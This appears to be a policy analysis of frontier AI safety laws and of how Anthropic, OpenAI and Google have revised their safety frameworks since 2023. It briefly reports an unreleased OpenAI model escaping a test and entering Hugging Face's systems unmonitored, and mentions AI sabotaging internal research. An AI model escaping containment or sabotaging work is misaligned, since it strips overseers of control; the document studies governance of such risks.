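The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the ten subjects. They must file a statement of who owns and runs the company, renew it every two years, and pay for the office that oversees them. That office, part of the state's financial regulator, can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it could ask for more information as models change without waiting for a new law. This power may be the most important difference from California. But New York copied California's four kinds of incident, so an event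 like the Hugging Face break-in still might not count. If it did, the developer would have only 72 hours to report it.

The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. These requirements are much firmer than Anthropic's promise of a yearly check on its procedures, because Illinois sets the terms and Anthropic can't drop them.

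Even so, the audit tests only whether a developer complies with its own framework. If Halden set its threshold for biological weapons far too high and applied the framework faithfully, an honest auditor could give it a clean report.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The code of practice sets out in detail how companies can show that they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same legal duties but no agreed way to show that it meets them.

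The safety chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This is why OpenAI's legal framework covers manipulation, even though the company had dropped persuasion from its own framework a year earlier.

OpenAI's framework shows how a signatory puts the chapter into practice. The company sorts models into tiers of risk, then decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. In a model report, it records its test results, its reasons for the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If something undermines the reasoning or the results, such as a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do, OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates the report as appropriate.

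It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update one if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. Because releases are now so frequent, the second exception could apply often.

There already seem to be too few tiers. Astra has presumably reached the highest one for cyberattack, which matches Critical, so a more dangerous later model would be placed in the same tier.

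Unlike California, Europe requires a company to justify to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, its view that the risk is acceptable. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single penalty.

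### The White House accord and Congress

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Duball calls the accord a self-regulatory framework. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

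The companies will choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled, so a company might reasonably hire a firm that knows finance and security and then find that it needs one that can judge a biology test. The accord could still help, because it includes Nvidia and Meta, and because companies that have already hired auditors for one purpose will be better prepared for Illinois's requirements in 2028.

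Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would go much further, but none has passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

### Floor or ceiling

Supporters think these laws raise minimum standards without fixing rules that will soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies know most about the risks, so the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose what they find, and uses the results to write better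 laws later. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

Companies may treat the legal minimum as all they need to do, and making them liable for breaking their own frameworks makes this more likely. Suppose Halden promises an uplift trial for every new model, and a rival promises trials "where appropriate". If both skip a trial to meet a deadline, Halden has broken the law and its rival probably hasn't. Halden's lawyers would then advise it to copy the rival's wording. The FGF already contains plenty of such wording, including a statement that OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts.

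Lawmakers can also lower the minimum requirements while they negotiate. A California State Assembly committee's version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't. New York then replaced much of its own text with California's. Illinois used the same text but went further than California by adding the audits back.

A legal minimum would become a ceiling most directly if meeting it protected a company from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different bill from the one that became law, proposed such protection in February. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would have been liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly, not if it was merely careless. California's approach is much better because it requires publication without making it a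 defence.

For now, the laws seem to set a low minimum that the largest developers exceed. California requires only summaries of risk assessments, while Anthropic and OpenAI publish book-length system cards. If they began to publish only what the law requires, anyone could see the change by comparing one year's cards with the next. Weaker commitments in the compliance frameworks would be harder to spot, because a company can qualify a firm promise with "where appropriate" without making the document any shorter. New York's requirement for detail and its power to write new rules are the best protection against this so far, provided the state uses them.

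## How the commitments have changed since 2023

Companies can revise a voluntary framework whenever they like, and Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its RSP. A new version can weaken a promise without making it any shorter, so it helps to ask the same five questions about each version:

- What triggers action: a test score, a described ability, or the company's own conclusion?
- What must follow: a named safeguard, a result that safeguards must achieve, or only a document?
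- How binding is the verb: "will", "expect to", "aim to" or "recommend"?
- Who can waive the commitment, and on what grounds?
- What do outsiders get to see?

Suppose Halden originally promised not to release a model that scored above 50 percent on the virology test until outside testers had failed to break its safeguards. Halden now promises that if it determines that a model gives significant uplift, it will apply appropriate safeguards and may consult outside testers. Both promises say what Halden "will" do, so a reader who checked only for that word would miss three changes. The trigger is now Halden's own conclusion rather than a score, the safeguards no longer have to withstand attempts to break them, and outside testers no longer have a guaranteed role.

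Loosening a rule can improve it. For example, if the virology questions had leaked into H4's training data, Halden would be right to stop relying on the score.

| Version | Trigger | What must follow | How binding | Who can waive it | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 (2023) | Tests fixed in advance, with a sixfold margin | A pause until the next level's safeguards are ready | Firm | Anthropic, in an "extreme emergency" | Test results, where possible |
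| RSP 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | No good case that the model is well short of a threshold | The same, with safeguards defined by what they achieve | Firm | Anthropic, if a rival nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Key information on tests and safeguards |
| RSP 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Thresholds, and a calendar for reports | ASL-3 for known weapons; elsewhere mostly goals and reports | Firm for ASL-3 and reports, otherwise goals or recommendations | Promises to delay depend on rivals' positions | Risk Reports and safety goals, partly redacted |
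| PF (2023) | High or Critical in any of four categories | Safeguards that bring the rating down to Medium for release, or High for further development | Firm | Leadership decides; the board can reverse it | Independent audits, on a schedule OpenAI sets |
| PF (2025) | High or Critical in any of three categories | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies a standard | Firm, but vague | As before, and OpenAI can lower requirements if a rival is careless | Results and reasons for "major deployments" |
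| FSF 1.0 (2024) | Early-warning tests | A response plan | Mostly aims | Not described | Google was still exploring whom to alert |
| FSF 2.0 and 3.0 (2025) | A CCL | A safety case before general release | Firm for safety cases, recommended for security | Google, if other developers don't adopt similar rules | Google aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks |
| FSF 3.1 (2026) | A TCL or a CCL | Risk reduction at a TCL, a safety case at a CCL | As before | "The appropriate governance function" | Model cards and safety reports, as a practice |

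### Anthropic's original promise

Until February 2026, the RSP was a promise, in the words of its 2025 version, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" Anthropic had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The promise was much stronger because it covered training as well as deployment: thieves can steal an unreleased model, and the model can do harm inside the company.

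The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also make a case to the US government for regulation.

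The pause commitment therefore already depended on rivals sixteen months before Anthropic dropped it. But the promise was in the opening lines and the exception in a footnote, so many people understandably thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

The October 2024 version also loosened the rules on testing. Anthropic allowed itself six months of improvements after a model's main training before it had to repeat a full assessment, up from three. It argued that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test frequently at the expense of quality. It also dropped a rule that testers use 1 percent of a model's training compute for elicitation, and asked them instead to match the effort real attackers would make.

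One of the 2024 changes was stricter. Under the first policy, a model needed stronger safeguards if it failed tests that Anthropic had chosen in advance. Under the second, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough from the threshold. This mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. It explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than eight weeks later it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Under the old promise, it would have had to define the tests for ASL-4 by then.

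### The lapses Anthropic reported

When it published the 2024 version, Anthropic also listed four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the first policy.

| Lapse | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Removed the ambiguity |
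| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers | Began tracking such gaps |
| It had not designed the tests in one domain to show the sixfold margin | Dropped the margin |

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. The elicitation lapse was probably the most serious, and the only one Anthropic addressed by changing its conduct rather than its rules. Changing a rule was reasonable in some cases, since a three-day delay made nobody less safe. But Anthropic found the lapses, judged how much they mattered and rewrote the rules without any outside involvement.

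Outsiders would probably never have learned of these lapses if Anthropic hadn't published them. Anthropic has since made such problems easier to find. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on the reports, and since early 2026 employees have also been able to ask informally whether something would break the policy.

### The change to ASL-3 security

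In May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It called the change a "minor revision".

Anthropic gave two reasons besides its argument about jailbreaks. The first was that few employees would be capable of stealing a model, so employees did not change the risk much. The second concerned models that could automate AI research, which the standard also covered. Anthropic said the main danger with these was that the AI itself might sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

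Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic. He says some people at the company had believed the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated technical staff who were authorised to use the weights, a goal he thinks was unrealistic in the time available. This suggests that feasibility influenced the change, alongside the analysis of threats.

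If Anthropic could not have met its old standard before the launch, amending the standard let it avoid delaying the launch or admitting a breach. The new wording may well have been right for weapons that novices could make, but the change would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it months earlier.

### The argument for the 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a smaller set of firm promises, a list of public goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the Risk Reports. Anthropic set out its reasons in a post accompanying the new version. The argument has six steps:

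1. The total danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does.
2. If one careful developer pauses alone, developers with weaker protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
3. One company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible".
4. When a model approaches a threshold, the evidence is usually too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act.
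5. Governments are not close to requiring such safeguards from everyone.
6. A company should therefore promise only what it can achieve alone, and publish its goals and its assessment of the remaining risk.

Anthropic's main example of ambiguous evidence is biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models appeared before the results were ready.

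Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. That was the right decision, since outsiders would have found it harder to criticise a weak standard than a missing one.

### Which steps are in dispute

Most people agree that the danger depends on all developers, but the main dispute is about what happens when one of them pauses. Suppose Halden's next model would add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Pausing would avoid that increase, so it would make the world more dangerous only if it raised the risk from Halden's rivals by more than two points. This could happen, for example, if they won its customers or if Halden could no longer do research that would have made their models safer.

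Nobody can measure that second effect with much confidence, but it grows with the length of the pause. Rivals would gain little from a delay of two weeks compared with one of two years. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason not to promise an open-ended pause, but a weaker reason not to promise a short one.

The claim about ambiguous evidence is strong for biology but weaker for cyberattacks. When Astra broke into a browser and an operating system, OpenAI had evidence that most experts would understand. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company's experience with thresholds comes mostly from the dangers that are hardest to test.

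There is less disagreement about the strictest security, where the dispute is over whether Anthropic should have responded to the collective action problem companies face by promising less or by pushing harder for regulation. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they argue that by Anthropic's own logic it should be campaigning harder for stronger rules.

### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's verdict

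Karnofsky defends the rewrite as a correction of design flaws, not a response to any sudden danger, and wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise to pause. He says the old policy's greatest success was getting many teams at Anthropic to work together on resistance to jailbreaks, which was an ambitious but achievable goal. In his view, the goals for ASL-4 were so distant that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope the threshold was far away.

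Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted judgements about risk. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would force the company to stop, everyone involved had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions, but says he felt it.

This is probably the best argument for the change, though the rewrite did not remove the pressure completely. Anthropic still has a reason not to find that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold, because that finding can oblige it to delay its work or submit to outside review.

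Karnofsky accepts that it might one day be right for a company to pause alone, but doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions in advance. Without such conditions, though, the decision is left to people who may lose a great deal of money by pausing. A company could at least promise to hold a formal review, with outsiders present, when specified events occur.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic:

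- keep the promise and really pause, which could mean falling behind;
- keep it and invoke the exception, which would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small;
- drop it openly and add other measures.

They preferred the last. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they still thought the loss made Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably dangerous model, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that a frank Risk Report will not.

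Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic's starting point had changed. The company used to begin with strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could produce the same result when the companies all know what the others are doing. When none of them is sure, Anthropic keeps the strict safeguards under the old rule but the weaker ones under the new rule.

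They wanted Anthropic to make additional firm promises that would be only a small burden, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability level. They also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it broke the firm promises that remain.

### What the public goals have achieved

The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress in public and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had completed two goals, launching a set of ambitious security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Both were easy to achieve, since a company can launch a project that doesn't succeed. Anthropic has since replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

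In February Anthropic set a more demanding goal on jailbreaks, which was to build an internal method at least as good at getting past its biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological safeguards between April and September.

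The goal had a deadline and a stated comparison, so the result gives Karnofsky's view some support. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself. One good result also doesn't show how Anthropic will behave when a goal conflicts with a launch, which is the situation the old promise was meant to cover.

### The criticism and the pause of November 2026

The argument became much more public on 18 November 2026, when critics of Anthropic published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Techkoll's *Anthropic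 har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

The statement mostly challenges the part of Anthropic's argument about being at the frontier. If Anthropic is setting the pace, it can't as easily argue that a pause would let less careful developers do so. A long list of signatures isn't evidence for either side, and the signatories have very different views about AI.

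Twelve days later, Anthropic nevertheless stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed training.

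Anthropic's chief executive made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through this period safely. He proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also says Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, which goes further than the RSP's rules on outside review.

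Anthropic's defenders can cite the pause as a case where it held back a model without a promise forcing it to. Critics can argue that if a company can slow down alone in November, the case against promising to do so was weaker than it looked in February. OpenAI had also slowed down alone, in August. Neither company stopped all development, so these pauses are better evidence about short, partial pauses than about the long ones that worried Anthropic.

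The commercial cost may also be smaller than companies fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay.

It isn't clear how much of this the RSP required. According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported in mid-November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. But Amodei describes the company's steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current RSP. Until Anthropic's policy includes the conditions for such a pause, outsiders can't tell when this one should end or when the next should begin.

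### OpenAI's change from four levels to two

Under its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every risk category, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the Low and Medium levels and the ceiling based on them. OpenAI now asks whether safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It described the new requirements as stronger, and in one way they are, because the old rule relied on repeating the capability tests with safeguards on, which OpenAI now considers flawed.

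OpenAI loosened its rule for Critical models in one important respect. In 2023, safeguards had to bring a Critical model down to High before OpenAI could continue developing it. In 2025, OpenAI only had to specify what safeguards would be adequate. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI would have had to show in August 2026 that Astra's safeguards worked.

OpenAI also narrowed its rules on elicitation. The first version of its Preparedness Framework called for testing models fine-tuned for the specific kind of misuse being tested. The second calls for this only when OpenAI plans to release the weights, and otherwise relies on models trained to rarely refuse. Fine-tuning every model for every danger would be slow, but someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model for a particular misuse, so tests under the older rule better measured the risk from theft.

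The clearest improvement concerns misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version "clearly better" overall and welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, since the old version had only one sentence on alignment. But it finds the planned safeguards against misalignment inadequate and objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework commits the company to little.

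OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again, but it was still using the 2025 categories in November 2026.

### Google's additions

Google's first framework listed five security levels, from 0 to 4, but did not match them to particular capabilities. In February 2025 Google recommended a security level for each Critical Capability Level and began to require safety cases before general release. It also described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. In October 2024 Anthropic had widened an exception that let it lower its safeguards if rivals were careless, and OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would respond to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite by lowering their commitments, but by then all three companies had already made their commitments depend on what rivals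 did.

The September 2025 version of Google's framework added manipulation to the risks it covers. It also extended safety cases to large-scale internal use of models that had reached the thresholds for AI research. This was probably Google's most valuable change, because a company can do a lot of research with a model before releasing it.

In April 2026 Google added the lower TCLs and a section on governance. It also merged the misalignment and AI research domains, so readers can no longer compare each one separately with older versions.

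### Stricter, looser or only clearer

| Commitment | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pausing when safeguards fall short | Looser | It now applies only in certain competitive positions |
| Anthropic: security against sophisticated insiders | Looser | ASL-3 no longer covers them |
| Anthropic: security against state thieves | Looser | A future requirement became an industry recommendation, though Anthropic had never defined it fully |
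| Anthropic: reporting on internal models | Stricter | Risk Reports must cover the most dangerous ones |
| Anthropic: separating promises from recommendations | Clearer | The old exception was easy to miss |
| OpenAI: limit on risk at release | Looser | A judgement replaced a fixed ceiling, though OpenAI now considers better evidence |
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment | Stricter | The first version barely mentioned them |
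| OpenAI: outside audits of test results | Looser | A planned practice became an option |
| OpenAI: choosing dangers | Clearer | It published criteria, and dropped persuasion under them |
| Google: internal use | Stricter | It now needs a safety case at some thresholds |
| Google: smaller but significant harms | Stricter | TCLs require a response |
| Google: security levels | Clearer | Each CCL has one, but only as a recommendation |
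| Google: governance | Clearer | It describes reviews but names no decision-maker |

The companies have mostly become stricter about what they study and report, but looser about what would make them stop. This is partly because they have learned how hard it is to choose the right safeguards years ahead. Reporting also costs them much less than a delay, so the change suits them commercially.

### Two changes that all three companies made

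All three companies used to link their tests to growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI planned to test for every twofold increase, Anthropic planned to test for every fourfold increase, and Google aimed to test for every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it doubles in about 3.8 months (12 × log 2 / log 9), quadruples in about 7.6 months, and grows sixfold in about 9.8 months.

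The old testing rules applied during training, however long a company kept a model to itself. None of the current frameworks has such a rule. OpenAI and Google now test mainly before external releases, and Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a regular schedule. Companies release models so often that the new rules can lead to more tests than the old ones did. OpenAI and Anthropic still have rules for some internal models, but these apply only once the company recognises that a model is unusually capable.

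The companies also became less worried about autonomous replication at around the same time. Anthropic turned its threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024, Google dropped its autonomy level in February 2025, and OpenAI moved replication to its Research Categories in April 2025. Models of that period probably couldn't have survived for long on their own. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was not monitoring it. The model did not need to copy itself to cause serious trouble, so a replication threshold might not have caught it. But a fixed schedule of tests during training would have given OpenAI another chance to notice what it could do.
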